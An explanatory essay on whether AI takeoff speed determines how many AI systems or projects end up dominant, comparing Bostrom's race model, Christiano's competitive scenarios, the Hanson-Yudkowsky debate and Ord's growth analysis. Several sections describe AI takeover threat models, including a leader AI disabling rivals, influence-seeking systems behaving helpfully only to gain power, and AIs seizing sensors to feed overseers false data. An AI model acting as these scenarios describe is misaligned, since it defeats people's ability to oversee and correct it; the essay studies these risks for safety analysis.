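# Does takeoff speed determine how many AI systems end up dominant?

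## What takeoff speed and polarity mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have argued since the 2000s about how long that period would last. Much of their interest comes from a belief that the speed of the takeoff determines how many AI systems, or how many of the organisations that build them, end up dominant. On this view, a fast takeoff lets whoever is ahead at the start leave everyone else behind, while one that lasts many years gives rivals time to catch up, so nobody ends up in sole charge.

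That belief combines two claims, that a fast takeoff gives one winner and that a slow takeoff gives many. Neither implies the other, so each needs its own evidence. If every takeoff ended with one winner, whatever its speed, the first claim would be true and the second false. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an AI safety textbook from a French research centre, makes both claims tentatively. It says a fast takeoff "might be more likely" to end with one system ahead, because the first to make rapid progress could outpace the rest, and a slow one might give more actors time to close an early lead.

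"Determines" could mean three things here. If speed necessitates the number of dominant systems, a single coherent counterexample refutes the claim. If a fast takeoff only makes a single dominant system more likely, the claim is compatible with many counterexamples, and testing it means changing the speed alone, with the leader's head start and the rivals' defences held fixed, to see whether the odds change. On the weakest reading, speed and the number of dominant systems only tend to occur together because something else causes both. For example, a secret breakthrough inside one laboratory could cause both a leap in capability and a long lead, and the lead would then be due as much to the secrecy as to the leap.

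Some definitions of takeoff speed include how concentrated AI progress is. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, introduces the old dispute as one between a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") and a continuous acceleration spread more widely. If "fast" means "within a small group", then fast takeoffs favour small groups by definition. Testing whether speed affects the number of winners requires a measure of speed that doesn't depend on how many winners there are.

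### Three measures of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, used the calendar. In his scheme, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises for a reading group, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The clock starts at roughly human-level machine intelligence and stops at a level vastly beyond it. Bostrom also offered a simple equation for the pace in between:

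rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation describes the growth of only one system, so working out the number of dominant systems requires adding a second system and specifying how far behind it is.

Takeoff speed is hard to measure in calendar time because it is unclear when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, calls the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous". An AI system can outdo every human at one job and fail at another, so two careful people could disagree by years about when AI reached human level.

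Christiano avoids that problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The distinction depends on whether the world goes through a period of very rapid growth before growth becomes faster still. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary by present standards. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

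Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast-takeoff view, thought the economy was the wrong place to look for signs of takeoff. In a written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI system abruptly killed everyone, so there would be no warning in output statistics. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of world output would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a doubling.

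A third way to measure speed is to look for a sudden jump above trend. This method extends the past curve of a capability and expresses how far the new system exceeds it in years of progress at the old rate. CeSIA's textbook calls this property continuity, treats it as separate from speed, and describes it as a measure of "surprise". Its historical examples are nuclear weapons, which brought a discontinuous jump in explosive power, and computer processors, which improved along a fairly smooth curve.

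These measures can give conflicting results for the same trajectory. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trajectory in which AI improves gradually but remains too small a part of the economy to move total output until just before the end. One reply gives a numerical example. Suppose human output is 100, AI output triples every year, and AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is the sum of the two. The first doubling within one year comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total goes from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output grew from a little over 1 to 100, so the total rose from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. This takeoff therefore narrowly qualifies as slow by Christiano's definition.

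If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5, because the total then goes from 112.5 to 225. In the preceding four years AI has added about an eighth to the economy, which is far short of a doubling even with normal human growth included, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. But AI output grew by the same factor every year, and each point could have been predicted from the earlier ones, so people who use "slow" to mean "smooth" would call the takeoff slow. If "human level" means AI output equal to all human output, and "far beyond" means a hundred times that, the crossing takes two years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

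This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of perfect substitution. In the reply, one participant expected humans and AI systems to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would spread the growth over more years. The other thought this effect was small enough to ignore, but said that changing their mind about it would lead them to consider a slow takeoff likely.

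The measures disagree partly because they time different things. Bostrom times the growth of AI capability, while Christiano times what the economy does with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those forecasts are now dated, but the 69-year gap shows how far apart the same experts can place capability and its use.

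The word "slow" adds to the confusion. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to using it for a smooth takeoff, which might well take less calendar time than a sharp one because each generation of AI helps to build the next along the way. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress gives the sort of forecast that people had called "slow". As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports it, AI systems go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

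The length of a takeoff in calendar time matters most directly for how many AI systems end up dominant, because a rival's lag is measured in weeks and months rather than in doublings of world output. Sudden jumps in capability also matter, because nobody prepares a defence against a capability they do not expect.

### Leads, gaps and domination

Polarity is the number of AI systems or projects that dominate once the takeoff is over. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several shape it by cooperating or fighting with one another.

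In Bostrom's account, a decisive strategic advantage can lead to a unipolar outcome. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) defines this advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder may not use it, but using it fully would produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. How much advantage is enough also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

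Dominating the world requires a much larger advantage than beating the runner-up. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and later added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output. One reader replied that this threshold was too high, because a project need not out-produce the world if it can overpower the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Measuring takeoff speed cannot settle how large an advantage a project needs.

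Two quantities describe how far ahead a leader is, and people often run them together. Lead time is how long, in calendar time, a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader is than the follower at one moment. If capability multiplies by a factor *g* each year, and the follower travels the same path *L* years behind, then

capability gap = *g*^*L*

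If the leading project is six months ahead and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, which is a small advantage. If capability doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, since capability has no agreed unit, but they show why a faster takeoff is supposed to favour one winner. With the lead time fixed, faster growth widens the gap. According to KatjaGrace, leading projects in several historical technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

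The formula also shows that the argument depends on the lag between projects as well as on speed. A three-day takeoff is unlikely to produce a sole winner if the runner-up is three minutes behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe as a "natural first thought" the idea that one should expect a unipolar outcome if the first powerful system gathers power quickly *compared to the lag* before the second one arises. They think even this version lacks clarity and specificity.

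Lead time also shrinks through spillover, the spread of a leader's advances to rivals by publication, trade, copying, staff moves or theft. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post that introduces a research report of the same name, cites Britain's former monopoly in machinery and the United States' former dominance in semiconductors, both of which eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. Its recent example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The post warns against reading too much into this, since rivals' economies can diverge even as their capabilities converge.

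### What to count

The discussion so far has not distinguished AI systems from projects, but how many end up dominant depends on which are counted. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI agents that pursue their own goals. Bostrom describes a race between projects, meaning the companies, state programmes or other bodies that build and control the most advanced AI. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the report behind the post, compares economies.

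The choice can reverse the verdict on a single case. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary suggested that the Manhattan Project may have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage, had it been willing to bomb Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. KatjaGrace found this plausible for the country, already a large fraction of the world, but thought that any small group inside the project would have struggled to dominate anyone. (Another reader doubted that a few bombs would have stopped the Soviet Union at all.)

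One project may run many copies of its AI system, all working for that project. It may also sell copies to thousands of customers, who then use them against one another.

This report counts centres of control. All copies that serve one project count as one, while copies of the same AI system held by competing owners count as several. An AI system that has escaped its makers and acts for itself counts separately from them. Where a model compares countries, each country counts as one.

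Speed and polarity are defined separately, so they can combine in four ways, and the literature contains at least one worked-out scenario for each. If speed always determined the number of winners, two of the four cells below would have to be empty.

| | One dominant system or project | Several |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | "Brain in a box", the scenario most readers remember from Bostrom's book | "Flash Economy", by Andrew Critch |
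| **Slow takeoff** | "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", by Daniel Kokotajlo | "What failure looks like", by Christiano |

In the table, "fast" means a sudden jump in capability and "slow" means no such jump. Bostrom instead classifies takeoffs by duration, so the Flash Economy, which takes several months to unfold, would be a moderate takeoff.

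## Fast takeoff with one winner: Bostrom's race between projects

The standard argument that a fast takeoff produces a single winner comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compared how long a project takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence with how far behind the next project is. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, a lag of a few months hardly matters, and several projects go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

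The conclusion therefore depends on how long the lag is. Bostrom based his estimate mainly on the Cold War, using six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
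| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Every lag in the table is longer than a fast takeoff, as Bostrom defined it, and shorter than a slow one. The numbers are rough. For example, counting the Soviet Union's 1953 test of a bomb with some fusion reactions would cut the fusion lag from 36 months to about nine. Half of the lags are four months or less, and in many of these races the runner-up had help from spies and public information.

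Bostrom expected globalisation and better surveillance to shorten the lag between the leading project and its rivals, but doubted that it would disappear. Some project will happen to have better staff or ideas, and a rival with an inferior method may need many months to switch even if it can watch the leader closely. Adding competitors would not narrow the gap much. If finishing times follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between first and second place falls very slowly as the number of projects rises. Strategic technologies also seldom attract more than a handful of serious contenders.

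One reader of KatjaGrace's summary doubted that switching approaches would take long, since a government that could see the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. According to KatjaGrace, people who reject Bostrom's conclusion often do so for a different reason, which is that they doubt one project could overtake the whole world's capability in less than a month.

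Bostrom also saw that a leader could win even if others start before it finishes. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The leader's AI takes nine months to get from human level to what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. It takes three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to disable its competitors for good.

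Some invented numbers show how much the late acceleration contributes to the gap. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. If capability doubles between human level and the crossover, then grows 500-fold in the last three months, the leader finishes at 1,000 times human level while the follower is at about 1.6 times, a gap of about 630-fold. If the same thousandfold growth came at a steady rate over the year, the follower would be at 32 times human level and the gap would be only 32-fold.

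Bostrom pictured two cyclists on a steep hill, whose separation grows once the one in front passes the top and speeds down the other side. (Daniel Kokotajlo later used two cars for a similar purpose in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who model polarity formally, reject Bostrom's point about the shape of the takeoff.)

In the first nine months of the example, before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's AI comes from outside the AI. Katja Grace pointed out that this suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The follower might then make up some of its six-month lag before the explosive part begins.

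### How growth turns a lead into a gap

The earlier formula for the capability gap, *g*^*L*, assumes a constant growth rate. If *A*(*t*) is the leader's capability at time *t* on any growth path, and the follower is a time *L* behind on that path, then

capability gap = *A*(*t*) / *A*(*t* − *L*)

The gap is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown during the last *L* months.

Under exponential growth, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In both cases the ratio stays constant, so a leader that cannot dominate its rival at the start gains no further advantage by waiting. Christiano's threshold for outcompeting the world, a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, corresponds to about 13 doublings. A six-month lead would be that large only if capability doubled about every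 two weeks, assuming that productivity rises in proportion to capability.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a recent version of this argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Whether they would depends on how many doublings occur in that time.

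Hyperbolic growth is more extreme. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve heads towards infinity at a finite date *t*\*. In the simplest case *A*(*t*) is proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*), which gives

capability gap = 1 + *L* / (*t*\* − *t*)

With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower a year before that date, 7 times as capable a month before it, and more than 180 times as capable on the last day. The gap widens without limit as the date approaches, even though the follower is never more than six months behind.

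Bostrom calculated a similar path for a single system. Before the crossover, steady outside effort doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. Afterwards the AI also contributes to its own improvement, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within just under 18 months of the crossover. A follower six months behind on the same path would by then have grown less than fourfold since its own crossover, so the leader would be about 260 times as capable.

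Growth may also stop. Suppose both projects' capability doubles monthly at first, then levels off along an S-shaped curve at the same ceiling. A six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as the follower early on, about 32 times as capable when the leader reaches half the ceiling, and just under twice as capable six months after that. The gap eventually disappears, so the leader has to use its advantage before the follower catches up.

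All these results assume that the follower stays six months behind, and a faster takeoff could easily change that. If the whole process runs *m* times as fast and the lead is *m* times shorter, the gap at any given point on the curve is unchanged. An 18-day lead with a doubling every 18 days gives a twofold gap, just as a six-month lead does with a doubling every six months. A faster takeoff therefore widens the gap only if the lead time shrinks by a smaller factor than growth speeds up.

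Whether lead time shrinks depends largely on who gets the faster growth, and when. Suppose two projects are six months apart and each doubles its capability every six months, until the leader builds an AI that makes research ten times as fast. If the follower has to build its own such AI, the leader has six months of accelerated research alone. Its capability doubles ten times in that period, making it 1,024 times as capable as the follower by the time the follower's research speeds up. If the leader instead sells the AI to everybody on the first day, both projects accelerate together. The follower is then only 18 days behind, and the leader remains twice as capable.

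We cannot infer from Bostrom's historical lags which of these to expect, because an AI system might speed up the runner-up's remaining research, which a nuclear bomb or a satellite did not do.

The two projects may also grow at different rates. KatjaGrace noted that a large gap can come from an abrupt jump or from one project improving consistently faster than the others for a time. If the leader doubles every six months and its rival every seven, the ratio between them doubles every three and a half years, even though neither project's growth rate changes.

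### How long growth can accelerate

If the lead time is fixed, the gap widens for as long as the leader's growth rate keeps rising. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a mathematical study of how long that rise could continue under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

A common way to model this process borrows an equation from economics:

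d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

In this equation, growth is exponential if *r* is 1 and hyperbolic if *r* is even slightly greater, with no intermediate kind of growth. Hyperbolic growth means that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas an AI system has to design, train or modify something before the next round of improvement can begin. He calls the time one round takes the *generation time*.

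Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before it, which requires the time per round to fall towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many fit, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers design the computers they run on, so every doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. But rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter while capability stays finite at every date. This happens if they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, because their total length is infinite.

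Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Ord therefore concludes that explosive growth would by default be faster than exponential but would have no vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve becomes infinitely steep).

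Even without an asymptote, the leader's advantage in a race between projects can grow without limit. Suppose the leader's capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, as in Ord's example of growth without an asymptote. A leader with a six-month head start would be about 6 times as capable as the follower after six months, 54 times after a year and about 970 times after two years.

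A minimum generation time matters more, because it can stop growth from accelerating. Ord describes a plausible path on which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerates as machines take over the work, then improves exponentially at a faster machine pace, and finally levels off. If the doubling time falls from six months to one month, a fixed six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 at the start and 64 during the machine-paced phase, but gives no advantage once both projects reach the plateau.

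Ord suggests that an explosion might plateau far below the limits of intelligence, either for lack of training data or because of flaws in the AI that started it. Wu (2022) makes a related objection to Bostrom in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*: if the leader hits a bottleneck, the systems behind it have time to catch up.

Ord does not model a second project, but mentions as one danger of recursive self-improvement that it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. That follows from the formula if the rival stays a few months behind, but not if the rival gets the same speed-up at the same time.

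It is also unclear what "64 times as capable" means, because the size of a gap depends on the scale, as Ord's discussion of chess shows. A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ignoring draws, a player with twice an opponent's strength wins two games in three, and one with 64 times the strength wins 64 in 65. That 64-fold gap is about 720 points on the Elo scale. We know what both figures imply about who wins at chess, but nobody has a comparable scale for taking over the world.

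### Do improvements stay with the leader?

Bostrom's argument relies on the leading project keeping most of its improvements to itself. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether it could, as a central question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

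Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", which he described as "a fast, local increase in capability" in a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else, and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. By "local" he meant that this would happen to one AI, because that AI would be improving itself. Sarma and colleagues likewise describe FOOM as a scenario in which one project's capabilities rapidly outpace the rest of the world. FOOM is therefore a claim about both how fast AI will progress and how many AIs will end up dominant, and evidence of fast progress supports only the first part.

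Yudkowsky also had a reason to think rivals would get little warning. On a scale that includes all possible minds, a village idiot and Einstein are very close together, though the distance between them looks enormous to people. An AI could therefore seem stupid for years while it climbed towards the bottom of the human range, and then pass through the whole range quickly.

Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on others' work. He based his case against a local explosion on how people make ordinary software, arguing in *How Different AGI Software* that if AI software resembles other software, no team will get very far ahead of the rest.

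Hanson thought one small team could get far ahead of the others only if its innovations were far more general than usual, helping with many tasks at once, and far more "lumpy", with much of the progress coming in a few large pieces. The team would also have to share little with others. KatjaGrace quotes Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, as saying he had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered more, and a single insight supplies few of them.

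Supporters of a local explosion can reply that AI may depend more on mathematics and basic theory than ordinary software does, so one discovery could improve everything at once. Hanson acknowledged that this could support their view but saw no evidence for it. He asked them to assemble a dataset of software projects and innovations and show that AI was different.

This was a reasonable request, but such a dataset could not have settled the matter, because it would have covered software that people improved, and Yudkowsky's claim was about software that improves itself. Hanson doubted that AI would improve AI as quickly or as locally as Yudkowsky expected, though he did not deny that it would help.

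KatjaGrace similarly asked why intelligence should explode when money, which people can also invest to get more of, grows at a fairly steady rate. One reader answered that improving one's own cognitive architecture would be an entirely new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would itself look explosive to people in a premodern society. This is a reason to expect faster growth, but it doesn't explain why the growth would stay within one project.

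Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had suggested in his dispute with Hanson. This is evidence against the view that large gains must wait until AI can redesign itself. But the number of winners depends on whether gains stay with the project that makes them, and the speed of deep learning doesn't settle that. AI progress could be as fast as Yudkowsky expected and spread as widely as Hanson expected, in which case *L* would be very short and the leader would gain little from the speed.

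### Spillover, interference and willingness

A fast takeoff ends with one winner only if little of the leader's progress spills over to rivals, rivals cannot stop the leader, and the leader is willing to use its advantage. Takeoff speed affects each of these conditions but does not guarantee any of them.

Christiano, in his contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A small group normally sells or leases its invention, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. KatjaGrace gives the example of writing, whose inventor could have imagined using it in secret to improve ever faster, but would probably have been wrong to hoard it in a bid to take power alone. A project that expects to become superintelligent within a week has much less reason to look for customers,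 so a very fast takeoff would discourage this spread.

Bostrom gave further reasons why spillover might weaken. A project that is too far behind may be unable to understand or use the leader's advances. He compared it to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back for the riders in front to shelter him from the wind. An AI system whose parts all share its goals would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to recruit. But Bostrom conceded in a note that an AI could be especially easy to steal, since a thief can send software over a network or carry it on a portable drive.

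Theft is now one of the main objections to the idea of a decisive lead. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. A huge lead is unlikely as long as well-resourced thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The thief also needs the skill to use the model and improve it. If capability doubles monthly, a rival that starts six months behind and steals each new model a month after its completion faces a twofold gap instead of a 64-fold one.

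Rivals might also interfere directly. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. In the fastest takeoffs, outsiders would have no time to react once the takeoff had begun. They could still act beforehand if they saw it coming, but Bostrom thought intelligence agencies might miss the signs.

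It also does not necessarily protect the leader afterwards. Wu notes that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and that the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Competitors can make the same discovery during such an interval. They need only enough technology to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the technology to dominate everyone. *Against racing to AGI* similarly suggests that comparatively slow progress in robotics may prevent a leader in AI from manufacturing advanced weapons quickly.

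Suppose the leading project reaches superintelligence in a three-day takeoff, with its rival six months behind, but needs a year to build the weapons that would let it dominate. The rival will have its own superintelligence halfway through that year, so even a three-day takeoff doesn't give the leader enough time alone. If the leader could win by persuasion or by breaking into computers, it might need only days.

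The leader must also be willing to dominate. Bostrom thought that the United States might have been able to use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to take control of the world. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology, but Stalin rejected it.

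Bostrom listed several reasons why people in such a position might hold back. A war of conquest brings heavy losses, its outcome is uncertain, and most people would not risk everything they have to gain more. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five.

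Bostrom thought these considerations would restrain a superintelligent AI much less. It might want unlimited resources and judge its chances more accurately, and as a unified agent it would have no fellow conspirators to fear. A large enough technological lead could also make conquest cheap and bloodless, which might tempt governments too. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as a weapon that will give "a decisive military advantage" and urges democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

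Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to seize power apply most clearly to an AI that acts for itself. If a company or government still controls the AI, the people in charge may distrust one another as much as any other conspirators. However, Bostrom thought they might by then have new ways to make binding agreements.

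## Slow takeoff with many systems: Christiano's competitive world

Christiano's case for expecting several winners starts with the claim, made in *Takeoff speeds*, that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so a project that then took the lead would do so in a world that already had strong AI. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and the first project to make the jump faces opponents with nothing comparable.

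Smooth progress guarantees that a slightly weaker AI exists, but a rival may not own it, since the leader could have built every earlier version itself. Christiano expects rivals for commercial reasons. If a project can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of "absurd profits". A group that spent less money sooner could also gain a large military advantage and use it to seize the later project's assets.

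That "somebody" might still be the leader, which could spend the profits on extending its lead. The argument therefore depends on there being many strong competitors, which Christiano expected. In the 2021 debate he estimated that about $10 billion a year was being spent on AI research, and thought this might reach trillions before a takeoff. He granted that DeepMind's game-playing programs had improved quickly, but thought it was easier to get far ahead on a problem that few people had spent money on. A project with a clever new method for general AI would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions on the same problem.

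Christiano also argued, in an exchange with Kokotajlo, that a leading project has to trade. It needs chips, energy, data and other companies' private inventions, and it pays for them by selling what it makes. A project that hoards its advances earns less, buys less computing power and falls behind. This is a good reason to expect the benefits of AI to spread, but a weaker one to expect the technology to spread, because a company can sell the use of an AI system while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo, paraphrasing the whole view on the AI Impacts website, includes theft as well as trade, and adds that coalitions would form to counterbalance whichever project was ahead.

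### Is almost as good almost as powerful?

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker precursors would exist but denied that they would matter much. He argued that an AI with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no currency launched a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

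His clearest example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, but if each is 1.001 times as large, it explodes. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk and the second has grown by a factor of about 22,000, even though their physics is almost identical. If self-improving AI has a threshold like this, a runner-up just below it would have almost none of the leader's power despite having nearly the same technology.

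Yudkowsky also doubted that precursors would be deployed in time. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. If regulators keep AI off the market, rivals cannot use it to grow rich or well armed.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on the speed of programming well before anything more dramatic. Coding assistants have since come into everyday use, which supports his view that weaker systems would come first, but there could still be a sudden jump at a higher level of capability.

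### How the slow scenarios stay multipolar

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways humans could lose control without any single AI system winning. Both assume that many organisations have deployed AI throughout society, which he thought "becomes less and less likely as things get faster". With a fast enough takeoff, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside one AI laboratory. This is about the most direct link he draws in these scenarios between takeoff speed and the number of dominant systems, and it is a claim about likelihood.

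In the first part, AI systems get very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and those goals drift away from what people want. Companies manipulate customers, and police forces create a false sense of security. Competition keeps the systems in place, since a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may be no identifiable moment when people lose control, because human reasoning has less influence each year. Christiano's scenario extends to the settlement of space, where present human values are one force among many.

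The second part adds AI systems that seek influence because influence would help them achieve a wide variety of goals. Training can favour these systems by accident, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave helpfully as long as doing so gains them influence. The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thought this failure would probably begin during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. The shock causes a few systems to fail, their failures cause more, and the crisis leaves a number of powerful AI systems that humans cannot remove.

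*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, makes the competition between states explicit. AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the reasoning. For some time people could still shut everything down, but neither the United States nor China can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. People respond to each failure with more cameras, audits and treaties, and AI systems come to build and maintain all of these. Humans finally lose control when the machines seize or destroy the sensors and permanently feed themselves favorable data.

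The story depends on neither country falling far behind the other. American officials in it believe that being even a few years behind China could make their country irrelevant, so the same technology with a longer lag might have produced one dominant state. Christiano guessed that getting from a "kind-of-weird" world to the singularity would take 3 to 30 years, and he set the story near the short end. He thought a much slower takeoff would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

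Andrew Critch's "Production Web", one of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), replaces the states with companies. Automated firms trade materials, machines and services with one another until they can operate without any input from outside the web. No single firm is in charge, and competitive pressure to produce drives all of them. The point of no return comes when people can no longer stop the firms, which may be well before the firms use up the drinking water or oxygen that humans need and machines do not. (Critch's "Flash Economy" is a faster version.)

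*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose power even if no AI system seeks it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, think and pay taxes. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to give its citizens a say. The losses reinforce one another, since people with less economic power also have less influence over politics and culture. Once people lack the leverage to undo these losses, they become irreversible in practice.

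That mechanism does not depend on how many AI systems there are. A government could stop needing its citizens just as easily if it bought all its AI from one supplier. The other scenarios do require several systems, but only as a starting assumption. They show that a slow takeoff with many systems is coherent, but Christiano's argument from competition is still needed to show that it is likely.

### A slow start with a fast finish

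A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can end in extremely fast growth. In the debate he described a point at which AI makes the entire field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling of research speed might take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, research would become infinitely fast a year after the first doubling. (Ord's minimum time per round of improvement would prevent this, but perhaps only after a great deal of acceleration.)

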